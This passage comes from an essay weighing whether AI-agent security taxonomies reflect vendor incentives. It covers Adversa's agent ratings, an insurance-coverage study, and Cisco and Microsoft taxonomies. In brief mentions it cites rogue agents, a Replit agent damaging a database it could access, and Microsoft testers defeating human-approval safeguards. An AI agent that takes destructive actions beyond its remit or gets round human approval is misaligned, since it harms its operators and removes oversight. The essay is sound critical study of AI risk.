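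People who repeat such figures can leave out their commercial origin. Kodathala cites the 88% among his evidence that agent failures happen in production, and attributes it to "a 2026 enterprise survey" without naming Gravitee. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, but its source is an industry report in which 32% of organisations had suffered API breaches. According to the entry, the report describes no specific AI incident, so someone counting the monitor's entries could mistake a survey for an incident.

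### Adversa's ratings of 100 agents

In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) rate products instead of asking executives for their impressions. They score 100 agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage would follow, and how good the agents' defences are. Their company, Adversa AI, sells red teaming.

They classify 40% of the agents as having high exposure and weak defences, and only 11% as having high exposure and strong defences. These shares depend on the cutoff between high and low.

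More seriously, Neelou and colleagues report that public evidence supports only 17% of the credit they gave for defences, although they describe their profiles as "grounded in publicly verifiable evidence". Outsiders cannot check the protections behind the other 83%, so a buyer should not put much trust in an agent's exact position, though those protections may still exist and work.

Some of the other findings may partly follow from the scoring method. Neelou and colleagues report that whether an agent can run tools explains 76% of the variation in potential damage, but any sensible damage score would be higher for an agent with tools because it can do more. They also report that isolating an agent from other systems cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. This figure seems to compare scores they assigned, and does not show that isolated agents suffered 2.6 times fewer successful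 attacks.

Neelou and colleagues' advice is only partly self-serving. They tell buyers to spend first on limiting agents' identities and outgoing traffic, and to insist on isolation, none of which is red teaming. They also warn that an agent with few known flaws may have received little scrutiny. Their complaint about defences that nobody can verify suits a company that sells tests, but it is also a fair criticism of the market.

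### What insurers cover

Insurers have a different incentive, because they lose money if they misjudge which failures are common or expensive. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded whether the public documents for each product claimed to cover a threat, excluded it or left coverage unclear.

Each of OWASP's ten agentic risks has between four and seven products that claim to cover it. In this comparison, rogue agents are the only risk that ordinary cyber insurance does not clearly cover, and three exclusions apply to them, compared with two for each of the others. A likely reason is that cyber policies usually deal with unauthorised access, while an agent like Replit's may be authorised to enter the database it damages. The distinction is imprecise, because the paper combines excessive agency with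 tool misuse, which cyber insurance does cover.

Insurers also pay more attention to harm to outsiders. They say nine products cover copyright and other intellectual property claims, and several cover biased decisions. Neither risk has its own heading in OWASP's agentic list. The people affected can sue an insurer's customers, so the insurer has a direct financial reason to name these harms. A security firm that sells to the company running the agent has less reason to do so.

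The security guides also overlook the risk of a failure at one of the few companies that supply the underlying models. One faulty update could affect thousands of businesses at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found no public product that covers such losses across many insured companies. A popular security gateway could create the same problem if it failed for all its users at once.

Insurers' documents are still a poor measure of how dangerous each risk is. They are largely marketing material, and the paper warns that the coverage they claim may not match the contract. Some insurers have sold AI policies for less than two years, and none has published the loss data needed to check their judgement. A companion study of 3,054 recorded incidents found little relationship between how many products cover a risk and how often it occurs. Seven products cover model drift (a gradual loss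 of accuracy), which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

The insurance paper was written by employees of AIFT, which makes a product for testing and protecting AI systems, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025). In their disclosure, they state that they have no financial interest in the insurers, but they do not mention AIFT's business. That business probably had little effect on how they coded insurance documents.

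One insurer, AIUC, ties its policy to an audit against the AIUC-1 standard. If the standard misses an important risk, AIUC may have to pay for the resulting losses. Security firms rarely have to pay for losses caused by gaps in their taxonomies. In experiments by Dulleck and colleagues, liability was the most effective remedy.

### Products and the vendors' own categories

A firm's own taxonomy is a harder test than a marketing guide, because the firm chooses the categories as well as the emphasis. Cisco's taxonomy gives some support to both explanations. It has about three times as many subtechniques for harmful content as for failures of autonomy, and the company's existing classifiers screen for harmful content.

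Cisco added failures without an attacker to its taxonomy after well-publicised events such as the Replit deletion. The addition could be a response to those events, but it also fits the incentive view, because a company that already sells classifiers can turn the new labelling rules into a product.

Microsoft's published findings are harder to explain by commercial interest. Its testers defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, yet human approval makes customers more comfortable using agents, including Microsoft's own. Its taxonomy also includes unfair allocation, a category that offers a security business almost nothing to sell. Expertise explains these choices much better than commercial interest does. Microsoft's testing also falsified some predictions, but the company has not named them, so they can't help decide between the two explanations.

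Microsoft's 2026 additions all concern attacks, which fits both what security firms sell and what red teams are trained to do. OWASP's practitioners also ranked an attack, prompt injection, first, so the emphasis on attacks extends beyond companies' marketing.

Acquisitions could help separate the two explanations. When Check Point bought Lakera and CrowdStrike bought Pangea, the buyers gained new products on known dates. Researchers could compare what each buyer published before and after its purchase, without telling the people who code the documents which period each document came from.
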